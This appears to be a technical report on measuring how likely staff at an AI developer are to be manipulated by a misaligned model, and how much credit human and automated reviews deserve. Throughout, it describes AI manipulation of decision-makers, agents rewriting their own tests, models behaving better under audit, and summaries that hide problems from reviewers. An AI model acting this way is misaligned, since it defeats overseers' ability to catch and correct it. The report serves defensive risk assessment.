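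A developer also has to remove credit for supervision from the grade. The 2010 US system subtracted points for supervision, two of the current critical-sensitive categories depend on whether the holder could act without detection, and NPSA includes contingency plans in its impact score. Later checks already affect f in the formula, so a developer that also lowered C because a colleague reviews the decision would count the benefit of that review twice. The developer should therefore set C as if every check had failed.

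### Effective permissions

Job titles are a poor guide to what people can access. Production workers at NPSA's fictional company have logins for training and HR. Because the company has not properly separated its shared files, a production worker's password could give a competitor access to the client database and the research data.

A better measure is effective permissions, meaning everything an account can do, counting its group memberships, inherited rights, temporary exceptions and stored credentials. These can go well beyond what anyone meant to approve. An engineer with no direct permission to read the model weights might be able to join a group that has it, or edit a script that runs under an account that has it.

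To find such routes, an analyst can start from the asset and work backwards. The analyst lists every account that can read or change the asset, then every account that can grant that ability or alter code running with it, and repeats the second step until no new accounts turn up. The analyst can then compare what each account can do with what its holder's job requires. Under the principle of least privilege, which the IAEA recommends, people have only the privileges that are essential to their work. If an account can do much more than that, the company can remove the excess without estimating any probabilities.

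For manipulation, the analyst should also limit C to the extra harm that the employee's decision makes possible, beyond what the model can already do. If a coding agent runs under an engineer's credentials and can open a file without asking, it doesn't need to manipulate the engineer into opening it. Any danger from that access belongs in the assessment of the agent.

Permissions capture only part of a person's authority. The IAEA's headquarters manager might have almost no permissions on the facility's systems. Some authority is visible in software, for example in a rule that a named person must approve a release, but some exists only by custom. A team might restart a paused training run because a senior researcher said it was fine. To find customary authority, the developer has to interview staff and look at how past decisions were actually made.

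Permissions can also change quickly. An engineer may have administrator rights only during an on-call week. When a US government post moves to a higher risk level, the agency should start any upgraded investigation within 14 days, but a developer can add someone to an administrator group in seconds. Grades based on permissions need to come from live systems, because a spreadsheet updated quarterly would miss temporary rights.

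### Why multiplied scores mislead

Once an organisation has scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, it may multiply the two scores. This is common practice with risk matrices, which are grids that plot likelihood against impact, but NPSA does not tell users to do it.

In his 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Tony Cox found that a typical grid of this kind can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. If frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, using the grid can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Staff decisions at an AI developer probably follow that pattern, with thousands of routine code approvals and only a few changes to who can read the weights.

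This example uses invented numbers to show how a ranking can reverse. Each step on either 1-to-5 scale represents a factor of ten.

| | Permission to read the weights | Change to a shared test script |
|---|---|---|
| Uncaught compromised decisions a year | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood score | 1 | 2 |
| Harm from each | 10,000 | 100 |
| Impact score | 5 | 3 |
| Product of the scores | 5 | 6 |
| Expected harm a year | 10 | 1 |

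Multiplying the scores ranks the test script first, even though the expected harm from the weights permission is ten times greater. Adding the scores would give the right order, 6 against 5. Each point represents a factor of ten, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the underlying numbers. This works only if a point represents the same factor on both scales.

On most 1 to 5 scales, the size of a step is undefined. NPSA describes its own scale as relative, so there is no way to check whether the fictional company was right to rank damage to the robotic arm above the sale of staff details. If each step multiplies likelihood or impact by ten, the sale of staff details is ten times as large a risk as damage to the arm. If each step multiplies likelihood by ten but only doubles impact, damage to the arm is about 12 times as large a risk as the sale.

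NPSA presents its method as a simple way to explore threats and countermeasures by discussing them with the relevant parts of the business, and the grid can serve that purpose. A developer could use it to choose which decisions to examine first. But the scores should not go into the risk formula, because the steps between scores have no fixed size.

### Building the consequence weight

Another option is to sort decisions into bands, each representing ten times as much harm as the one below, and describe a reference event for each. The following scale is invented for illustration.

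| C | An uncaught wrong decision does about as much harm as this |
|---|---|
| 1 | A small team loses a day's work |
| 10 | A small team loses two weeks' work |
| 100 | Ten small teams each lose two weeks' work |
| 1,000 | The company has to repeat a major training run |
| 10,000 | A model's weights leave the company |

The lower anchors are easy to compare because ten working days are ten times one working day. Higher up, the assessors have to ask whether the company would consider ten repeated training runs as bad as one loss of weights. If they think the loss of weights is a thousand times worse than a repeated run, they should move it up two bands. They couldn't do this on a 1 to 5 scale, where nothing can score higher than 5.

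Some people will object that the harm from the worst outcomes can't be quantified. The US system has a category for such harm, "inestimable damage", which OPM defines as harm "too severe to be computed or measured". This category is enough to decide how thoroughly to investigate someone, but it doesn't provide a number to use in a formula. A developer that refuses to quantify the harm from an outcome can leave that outcome out of the total and compare its yearly probability with a separate limit, as in the one-in-a-million example for exfiltration.

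Each decision has its own weight, and a role's grade is the highest weight among the decisions its holder can make. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an engineer can grant access to a model's weights and also approves changes to the monitoring system. One such change would hide a type of agent activity. The assessors judge that if the engineer mistakenly approves it and nobody catches the mistake, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model's weights are lost. Otherwise, a small team loses two weeks of work. The expected harm is 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 10, or about 110, so the decision goes in the 100 band. The engineer's role is still graded 10,000 because of the power to grant access to the model's weights, but applying that figure to every monitoring change would overstate the risk about a hundredfold.

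The assessors should record the assumptions behind each weight, as NPSA advises for its scores, so that a later reviewer can challenge the 1 in 100 as well as the final band. If they cannot agree on a band, they should carry both values through the estimate. Even when they agree, rounding to the nearest band can move a weight up or down by a factor of about three, so two decisions in the same band may differ almost tenfold. A developer should therefore not rely on small differences between totals built from these weights.

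### Stigma and secrecy

Employees may resent a document that ranks them by how much damage they could do. Grading posts instead of people answers much of this concern, because anyone in a given post would receive the same grade, which implies nothing about their honesty or gullibility. The document should exclude test results showing how easily a particular person was misled. The company can also commit to using the grades to remove unnecessary permissions and strengthen review, and not to use them in decisions about pay or promotion.

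Grading by role works less well when only one person does a job. If maintaining the production line received a high grade at NPSA's fictional company, everyone would know which engineer it referred to. Effective permissions raise the same problem because they belong to individual accounts. One safeguard is to let people see their own grade and correct the facts behind it. For the vetting that follows a grade, the Code of Federal Regulations similarly requires an agency that makes an unfavourable decision to give the person specific reasons and an opportunity to respond.

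A list of high-consequence roles would also help an attacker choose whom to approach. The IAEA recommends that operators protect information about vulnerabilities, divide it into separately controlled parts, and keep a tamper-protected record of who has read sensitive information. NPSA recommends sharing the asset register only with people who need it, such as security teams and relevant senior executives.

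At an AI developer, the potential attacker is a model that is already inside the company's systems. The grades must be kept out of its training data and out of every document store, code repository and chat tool it can search. Staff should compile them without the model's help. It also makes sense to store the consequence weights separately from any assessment of weak checks, because the two together would reveal which damaging decisions get the least scrutiny.

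Even if the list of graded roles is secret, a model that works across the company may see approval histories and code ownership records, and could infer many of the important roles from them. In the AISI incident, the agent identified and researched a project's maintainers by itself. Keeping the list secret still hides the ranking and the less obvious routes to sensitive assets.

It also makes the grades harder for outsiders to check. A developer could give reviewers the bands, their anchors and the number of posts in each, with names and job titles removed. A smaller group with full access could then trace a sample of grades back to live permissions. People in the highest-graded posts also need to know their own grades. The IAEA suggests extra security training for staff with access to sensitive systems because adversaries may target them, and a developer could share the grades as part of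 that training.

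## Estimating how likely a given decision-maker is to be manipulated

After the consequence weight is set, the next step is to estimate the exposure (n), attempt rate (a) and success rate (s) for the specific role. Company-wide averages are a poor substitute because the few people who can release a model may use AI less than other staff, and a misaligned model would have a stronger incentive to try to sway them.

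### Exposure and attempts

To measure exposure, the developer counts how many decisions of one type a role makes in a year, then checks a random sample to see whether an AI supplied any of the evidence for each decision, including summaries that a colleague passed on. In an invented example, infrastructure engineers approve 600 permission requests a year, and an AI supplied evidence for 45 of 50 sampled approvals. Exposure is then about 540 approvals a year, with a range of roughly 470 to 575 due to sampling error.

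An attempt should mean everything the model does to steer one decision. Ten misleading messages about one permission count as one attempt, because each trial used to measure the success rate also ends with one decision.

Laboratory experiments reveal little about the attempt rate. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, had an AI judge search policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. The cues appeared in 30.3% of responses when the researchers told the model to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a covert goal of changing the participant's mind. The researchers supplied the goal in both cases, so neither figure is an attempt rate for a workplace. In simulated conversations where the model only had to help someone decide, the figure was 1.9%. The eight cues would also miss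 a false technical explanation in a neutral tone, which would probably work better on an engineer.

An audit of the role's own AI sessions gives a closer estimate. If the true attempt rate is a, the chance of finding no attempts in N randomly chosen sessions is (1 − a)^N. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on a of about 3/N. So if auditors read 3,000 sessions, each concerning one decision, and find no attempts, they can put the rate below about 0.1%. This assumes they recognise every attempt. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles. Attempts are hard to recognise, and the AI judge used by Akbulut and colleagues agreed with human labels on only 57% of a set of difficult cases.

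A clean audit also applies only to the model that produced the audited sessions, and a model that detects signs of an audit may behave better during it. The developer should therefore also estimate the risk with a = 1, which represents a misaligned model that attempts manipulation at every useful opportunity.

### What persuasion experiments measure

Most of the experimental evidence concerns the success rate. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 paid participants in the UK, the US and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, while a control group read cards with arguments. Everyone could then use bonus money to act on their final view. The percentages below come from the paper's counts, and the rows on changed views include only people who began on the opposite side.

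| Outcome | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Donated to a campaign on the promoted side | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Switched preferred investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Put bonus money into their investment choice | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up bonus money for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

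The control column matters because a decision counts as compromised only if manipulation made it come out wrong. When the AI had a covert goal, 62% of its opponents switched investments, but 35% switched in the control condition after reading the cards, so the conversation accounts for about 27 percentage points. This may understate the effect of manipulation, because the cards were slanted too. A trial at a developer should compare manipulative advice with honest advice.

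The effect on actions was smaller. The same AI raised the share of people who invested their bonus by about 8 percentage points, and the differences in donations and supplement trials were not statistically significant. Approving a permission is an action, so a developer would probably overestimate s by using rates of changed opinion.

The paper also found that how often a model manipulates does not reliably predict how well it succeeds. In the policy studies, the explicit instruction more than tripled the frequency of manipulative cues but made no significant difference to any outcome. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while disparaging another group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. The researchers counted cues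 only in the policy studies, and in the health studies the explicit instruction raised switches from 41% to 55%. Still, a developer cannot infer s from the number of manipulative messages in its logs, or assume that halving those messages through training also halves the successes.

Results also varied by subject and country. The AI did best in finance and worst in health, and participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. We can't expect any of these percentages to hold for code review in a laboratory.

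*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people across four experiments, in which 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations. On UK policy questions, AI moved attitudes 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. These average shifts can't be converted into a success rate, but the closest figure is that 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

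The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied. A reviewer reading a long AI explanation of a code change is in a similar position, though the reviewer can run the code.

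An earlier test more closely resembled a staff decision. In Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024), participants made fictional business decisions from more material than they could absorb without help, while the model helping them secretly steered them towards the wrong answer. The most aggressive version of the model made correct decisions less likely but also raised suspicion. Subtler versions had no statistically significant effect. Some participants accepted the advice without scepticism, so Anthropic could not tell whether the model was skilful or the participants were apathetic or too trusting. This distinction hardly matters for estimating s, because the decision is wrong either way.

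The test was small and used 2024 models, so its null result for subtle sabotage is weak evidence about current ones. The hidden-task trials that Dassanayake and colleagues proposed would be a natural next step, but no developer appears to have published such a trial on its own staff.

### Does expertise protect?

The best evidence on experts who receive wrong advice from a machine comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with citations and let them revise. Twenty had at least ten years' experience after residency. Overall, the AI raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

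Only the 48 cases in which the physician was right and the AI was wrong matter for s. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of them, or 35%. They did so in 2 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the citations supported the AI's answer, and in 15 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

Those samples are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. A physician already inclined to accept an answer may have judged its citations more favorably. The AI also wasn't trying to mislead anyone, whereas a manipulative model could choose evidence that looks supportive. That would push more decisions into the group where experts resisted least.

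*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's predictions. In 38 of 560 assisted judgements (7%), an expert who had been right the first time followed the AI to a wrong answer. Earlier medical studies found similar rates of 6% to 11%.

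The 7% can't be compared directly with the 35% because it is a share of all assisted judgements, including those where the AI was right. Calculated the same way, the dermatologists' 17 reversals come to 2.3% of 736 decisions. The denominator for s is the number of cases where the advice was wrong and the person would otherwise have been right, so a developer that used the 7% figure would set s too low. The experts never repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency.

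More experienced people relied less on the AI, but they still relied on it. Reliance averaged about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the prediction) to 1 (adopting it). It fell by 0.06 from each of the four experience bands to the next, so people with over 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with under 5. Reliance rose when experts had only ten seconds per image. Time pressure didn't make wrong reversals more frequent, but it increased the average error in them from 19 to 28 percentage points.

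In the persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the subject (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they do not measure how much knowledge protected participants against the AI itself.

On this evidence, a developer might reasonably expect s to be lower for a specialist than for a novice on the same task. The evidence does not justify setting s near zero, or lowering it for seniority alone. A senior manager who approves work outside their own specialism may have less relevant expertise than the engineer who prepared it.

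### Susceptibility by role

Phishing tests are the main source of data on how susceptibility varies across a workforce. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) analysed a 15-month exercise in which a large company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. Staff who used computers mainly for one specialised program, such as shop workers at a point-of-sale system, fell for more emails than either office workers who used computers for everything or field staff who rarely used one. They may have done worse than field staff because their jobs require them to deal with email, while field staff can treat any message as unusual.

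Employees with more authority were not always less susceptible to phishing. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested AI-written phishing emails at a university and found higher engagement among faculty, research staff, and human resources and payroll staff. Student workers also engaged at a high rate. Payroll staff can change where money goes, so in this case a role with valuable access was also relatively susceptible.

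Time in the job also affects how likely someone is to be manipulated. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long exercise with over 1,300 employees. New staff made up less than 10% of the workforce during onboarding periods but about 25% of those deceived. If everyone received the same number of emails, new staff were deceived at least three times as often as their colleagues. A developer that gives broad permissions to recent hires should therefore estimate s for them separately.

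The two company exercises had opposite results for training. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, interactive simulations with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. But Lain and colleagues found that employees sent to a voluntary training page after a mistake later made more mistakes than the control group. A developer shouldn't lower s for trained staff unless it has measured the effect of their training.

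Phishing data can suggest which differences between roles to look for, but not the size of s. A phishing email is a brief message from an impostor that employees can safely ignore, whereas they cannot ignore an assistant whose output they need for their work.

### From paid volunteers to staff

Several differences between volunteers and a developer's employees probably affect s in opposite directions. Employees know the subject and have more to lose from a bad approval than someone deciding whether to donate a £1 bonus. They may also know that models can be misaligned. But they are often short of time, which increased reliance among the pathologists.

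It is unknown whether working with one AI system for months makes a person easier to manipulate. An engineer whose assistant has been right 500 times has a good reason to check it less, but may also have learned where it tends to fail. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants had no prior relationship with whoever was persuading them, and the typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective, and that it is not known whether repeated conversations with an AI sustain or compound its influence.

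Without repetition, the influence mostly faded. Participants who answered a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later still showed an effect, but it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This gives little protection to an engineer who approves a request minutes after reading the explanation. It matters more for a slow campaign to change someone's general views about safeguards, because the model would have to keep renewing its influence.

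The sizes of these effects are unknown, so no correction factor can convert the rate at which manipulation succeeds on volunteers into a rate for employees. A developer with no data of its own could start with a range of about 5% to 65%. The low end is near the click rate for a single phishing email, and the high end is the rate at which dermatologists abandoned correct answers for wrong ones that seemed well supported. This range is a judgement, and neither end comes from a model trying to manipulate an expert.

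Trials on the developer's own staff would narrow the estimate of how likely a given decision-maker is to be manipulated. Employees could agree in advance to occasional unannounced exercises, as many companies already do with phishing. In a copy of the real approval queue, a model would recommend a simulated harmful change to some staff and give honest advice to others, with a debriefing afterwards. The model should be at least as capable as the one in use, and the staff should have their normal workload.

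### How many trials a bound needs

The 3/N rule also applies to trials of s. If none of 30 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 10%. For very small samples, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/N), is better. If none of six attempts succeeds, the bound is 39%, which offers little reassurance about someone who can release a model.

The illustrative 0.1% yardstick for inability arguments is far more demanding because it also asks for 99% confidence. The calculation is:

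0.999^N ≤ 0.01, so N ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,603

Showing with 99% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 manipulation attempts succeed takes about 4,600 trials without a single success, or about 6,600 if one attempt succeeds. At 14 minutes each, the typical length of the policy conversations above, 4,600 trials take over 1,000 hours. If only two people can sign off on a decision, splitting the trials between them would mean about 13 weeks of full-time testing each. They would soon realise they were being tested, so the later trials would reveal little about how they behave at work.

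Testing a larger group makes it feasible to run enough trials, but the resulting rate describes the whole group rather than the decision-makers. If 4,600 employees are tested once each and the success rate is below 0.1%, the rate among the six who approve releases could still be much higher, because they account for only six of the trials.

### Repeated attempts on one person

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%.

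Attempts on the same person are not independent, because some people are consistently easier to mislead than others. Suppose, in an extreme, invented case, that one employee in 100 yields to 10% of attempts and the others never yield. The average is still 0.1%. If the model makes 1,000 attempts on one randomly chosen employee, the chance of any success is only about 1%, because it will probably have picked someone who never yields. If it picks an employee at random for each attempt, the chance is 63%. If it can identify a susceptible employee and make all its attempts on them, success is almost certain.

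This pattern was milder in the phishing exercise run by Lain and colleagues, where employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails. If clicks had been independent and equally likely for everyone, about 5,500 people would have clicked at least once and about 1,050 at least twice. In fact, fewer people clicked at least once (4,729), but more clicked at least twice (1,448). Part of this clustering of clicks came from the experiment itself, because a third of the staff saw no warnings on the emails and made well over half of the clicks.

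The beta-binomial, a standard model for clustered data, closely reproduces both counts with a correlation of about 0.06 between any two emails to the same person. If the same correlation held in manipulation trials, a developer that ran 46 trials on each participant would need about 210 people and 9,700 clean trials to establish the 0.1% bound. That is roughly twice as many trials as it would need with a new person each time.

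Attempts can also change the chance that later ones succeed. An employee who catches the model in a lie will probably be more careful and may warn colleagues. A failed attempt that nobody notices can make later attempts more likely to succeed by teaching the model which arguments the employee rejects. Useful, honest work between attempts may also build the employee's trust. A success rate from single trials misses these effects, so a developer should run some trials as a series over several weeks and compare the later attempts with the first.

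The risk formula adds up expected compromised decisions, so clustering of successes does not bias it as long as s is the correct average for the attempts the model actually makes. Clustering does change the chance of at least one success, so a developer that compares its estimate with a yearly probability limit should calculate that chance both with and without clustering.

### Estimating the rate for a small role

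A role held by six people will never produce enough trials for a precise estimate. The developer can also use results from other staff through partial pooling, which starts from the manipulation success rate in the larger group and adjusts it towards the role's own results. The weight given to the larger group depends on how much success rates vary between roles.

Suppose a company tests 400 staff with one manipulation attempt each, and 20 attempts succeed, a 5% success rate. None of the six attempts on release approvers succeeds. Those six attempts alone are consistent with a success rate as high as 39%. Applying the company-wide 5% to approvers would ignore the possibility that they differ from other staff in how easily they are manipulated.

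The developer might instead treat the company average as equivalent to 20 earlier trials on approvers with one success, which is a Beta(1, 19) prior. Under this prior, 95% of roles have success rates between about 0.1% and 18%. Adding six failures gives a Beta(1, 25) distribution, with a mean of 3.8% and a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 14%. The estimate for approvers is slightly below the company average, but the interval is still wide because there is so little evidence about them.

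This result depends heavily on the choice of 20. If the developer counted the company average as 200 earlier trials, the interval would shrink to about 2% to 8%, even though the developer would have no new data on approvers. A weight that large is reasonable only if the developer has tested many roles and found similar rates in all of them. If it has tested only one or two, it should use a small weight and report how the interval changes with other values.

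The developer can also test deputies, former holders of the role and people who prepare the same decisions. Their results deserve more weight than a random employee's because they resemble the approvers more closely. In a group of six, the developer may have to publish only the pooled estimate to avoid revealing individual scores.

The interval covers chance variation in the trials and differences between roles, but not the gap between a trial and real work or between the tested model and its successor. To allow for these gaps, the developer could repeat the whole estimate with s several times higher, for example 15% instead of 3.8%. It should also rerun the trials when it deploys a more capable model.

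## Giving credit for the checks around a decision

A misled employee's decision does its full harm only if nobody stops or undoes it in time. The check failure probability, f, is therefore 1 for a decision that takes effect immediately and that nobody reviews afterward. For any other decision, the developer starts from the later checks in the inventory entry and asks how often each one takes place and how often it would miss a compromised decision.

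An audit that finds the mistake only after the harm is done is useful for the investigation, but it earns no credit in f.

### The kinds of check

A second approver reviews a decision that a colleague has already made, and usually sees the colleague's approval and reasons. A two-person rule is stricter, because the system will not act until two authorised people have taken part, so nobody can skip the check when they are in a hurry. But the rule does not make the two people think separately. If an engineer calls a colleague over just to press the second button, only the engineer has judged the request. The formula treats the first person's mistake as the compromised decision and the second person as a check on it, because counting both as decisions would count the same event twice.

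An automated test runs every time and does not respond to flattery or urgency. But it covers only what its author thought of, and an agent that can edit the test can remove the check. A language model that reviews code, unlike a fixed rule, can be misled by an explanation. If it is a copy of the model that wrote the code, it may also share that model's goal.

Outside auditors usually read only a sample of approvals. If they read 10% and spot 80% of the bad ones they read, they catch 8% of all bad approvals. That may be enough to reveal a pattern across thousands of code changes, but it gives little protection against a single disastrous permission.

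A delay before a decision takes effect gives slower checks time to work. With a one-day wait, an auditor or an alert may stop a permission that would otherwise have been active within seconds. If no check happens during the wait, the delay catches nothing and f stays the same.

Reversal also depends on somebody noticing the mistake, and it may undo only part of the harm. Suppose a corrupted training dataset does 1,000 units of harm if the run finishes and 100 if staff stop it in the first week (these numbers are invented). If staff have a 70% chance of stopping it in time, the expected harm is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 370. Assuming that an early stop prevents all the harm would give 300. The developer can avoid this error by listing the harm from a stopped run and a finished run separately.

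### What chemical plants count as a layer

Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to judge whether the safeguards against an accident are sufficient. For each pair of cause and consequence, they multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the failure probability of each safeguard that qualifies as an independent layer, and they give no credit for other safeguards.

*LOPA*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), sets three conditions for giving a safeguard credit. The safeguard must be effective, meaning that it prevents the consequence when it works as designed. It must also be auditable and independent of both the initiating event and the components of the other protection layers.

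A product manual, GE Vernova's *Safeguards and IPLs*, illustrates independence with a vessel that could release high pressure into equipment downstream if its liquid level fell too low. A controller monitors the level and closes a valve. A low-level alarm counts as a separate layer of protection because it has its own connections to the process and its own hardware, so it still works if the controller fails. If the alarm took its reading from the controller, a single fault could disable both.

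The consultancy Primatech warns that the same safeguard may count as a layer of protection in one scenario but not in another, and that analysts often get this wrong. For example, a test suite may protect against an engineer's accidental bug but not against an agent that has permission to rewrite the tests.

In a manipulation attack, the initiating event is the model's attempt to steer somebody. A check is independent of that event only if the model cannot write or select what the checker reads, cannot influence the checker directly, and does not carry out the check. A record of approvals proves only that somebody clicked, so to make the check auditable, a developer could log which evidence the checker opened and occasionally insert a harmless request that ought to fail. According to *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, plants often don't consider auditability until someone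 has to do the audit.

Few human reviews inside an AI developer would meet all these conditions. But giving the rest no credit would overstate the risk, because a colleague who reads the same misleading request will sometimes notice the problem.

### Partial credit for dependent reviewers

Nuclear safety analysts have a method for giving partial credit. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook of human reliability analysis sets out five levels of dependence between one person's failure and the next. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces the formulas. In the table below, p is the chance that the second reviewer misses a problem when working alone. The last two columns assume that p is 5% for both reviewers.

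| Dependence | Chance that the second misses what the first missed | At p = 5% | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 5% | 0.25% |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 9.75% | 0.49% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 18.6% | 0.93% |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 52.5% | 2.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% |

All five are versions of one expression, d + (1 − d)p, where the degree of dependence d is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. A company gains little by hiring a better second reviewer while dependence stays high, because even someone who never missed anything alone would miss half of what the first reviewer missed. With the same 5% reviewer, reducing dependence from high to low cuts the chance of repeating the first reviewer's miss from 52.5% to 9.75%.

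The table applies to two reviewers after the compromised decision. If there is only one, that person's dependence on the misled employee still matters. In that case, f is the conditional figure, such as 52.5%, because the success rate, s, already includes the employee's own error.

These levels look more precise than they are. Yang and Park report that the handbook gave no documented basis for the values of d and recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park made a first attempt at new estimates using errors by student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. Their eight example pairs of actions had degrees of dependence between 20% and 100%, all above the handbook's moderate level. These examples lean towards high values because each pair had only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and a pair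 with none would have had an estimate of zero.

Their calculation is still useful, because a developer can apply it to its own reviewers. Suppose the developer plants 200 wrong approvals in a test queue. The first reviewer misses 40 of them, and the second misses 26 of those 40, or 65%. Working alone on similar cases, the second reviewer misses 20%. The degree of dependence is then (0.65 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 56%, slightly above the handbook's high level. With only 40 relevant cases, the plausible range is about 37% to 72%. These numbers are invented, but a fairly small exercise like this could replace a guess about dependence.

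### Two readers of one AI-written summary

Even if two reviewers are conscientious, work in different teams and never speak to each other, their checks may be almost completely dependent because they read the same summary. If the model left out the fact that would reveal the problem, neither reviewer can find it there.

Suppose the summary hides the problem in half of cases. In the other half, each reviewer independently misses the problem 5% of the time. Each reviewer then misses 52.5% of problems overall. Both miss about 50%, because they fail together whenever the summary hides the problem. Multiplying their individual miss rates would give only 28%. When the first reviewer misses a problem, the second also misses it 95% of the time, which corresponds to a d of about 0.9.

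Even if the summary hides the problem in only one case in 20, the second reviewer misses 54% of what the first missed, which is close to the handbook's high level of dependence. These calculations also overstate the value of the second review, because they assume that the omissions are unrelated to whether the first employee was misled. An employee who relied on the summary is more likely to have gone wrong when it left something out.

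Having more people read the same summary would add almost nothing. It would help more if one reviewer read the raw logs or the code and recorded a verdict before seeing the summary or the colleague's approval. If the model can edit the logs or choose which ones the reviewer opens, the checks still share a source of error.

### What second checks achieve in practice

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and checks influenced in this way did not significantly reduce medication errors. A company that measured only compliance would have thought this process was working well.

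*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, helps explain the result. Nurses had to obtain two signatures, were short of staff and time, and often knew both the medicine and the patient. One said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An engineer approving the fortieth routine request from a reliable agent could easily reason the same way. In a hospital simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants performed a median of one of the seven double-check items.

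Some evidence favours double-checking. *Incidence and root causes of medication errors by anesthetists* surveyed anesthetists at eight Ethiopian teaching hospitals and found a higher risk of errors among those who did not always double-check their drugs. The answers were self-reported, and people who check consistently may be more careful in other ways. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates compared with single-checking. Most of the comparative studies had not established whether the checks were independent, so independent checks may still help. A developer therefore has reason to withhold full credit from a second signature until it has tested what the second person catches.

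Software companies also face a problem of volume. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. By the end, the company had labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The number of changes had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

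The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share a human approved without comment stayed at about half. An approval without comment leaves the same record whether the reviewer read the change carefully and found nothing wrong or didn't read it at all.

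f depends directly on review coverage. If a human reviewer would miss 20% of manipulated changes (an invented rate), review at 89% coverage fails about 29% of the time (0.11 + 0.89 × 0.20). At 68% coverage, it fails about 46% of the time with equally careful reviewers. A developer should use the coverage for the type of change it is assessing, because it may require human approval for changes to access rules but not to documentation.

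He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that engineers later reversed, which they interpret as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They note that this measure misses many defects and incidents. Engineers are especially unlikely to reverse a change that a model has designed to go unnoticed. The company was also an unusually eager adopter of AI, so its numbers may not apply to other companies.

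A larger dataset suggests that human attention to code has declined more widely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. About 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use had a human review, and the rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a small number of prolific contributors may account for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for both groups.

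These figures measure how much review takes place, not what it catches. In a 2026 Northeastern University experiment with 107 developers, most participants failed to notice that their coding agent was pursuing a hidden harmful goal, according to the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*

### From a list of checks to a value for f

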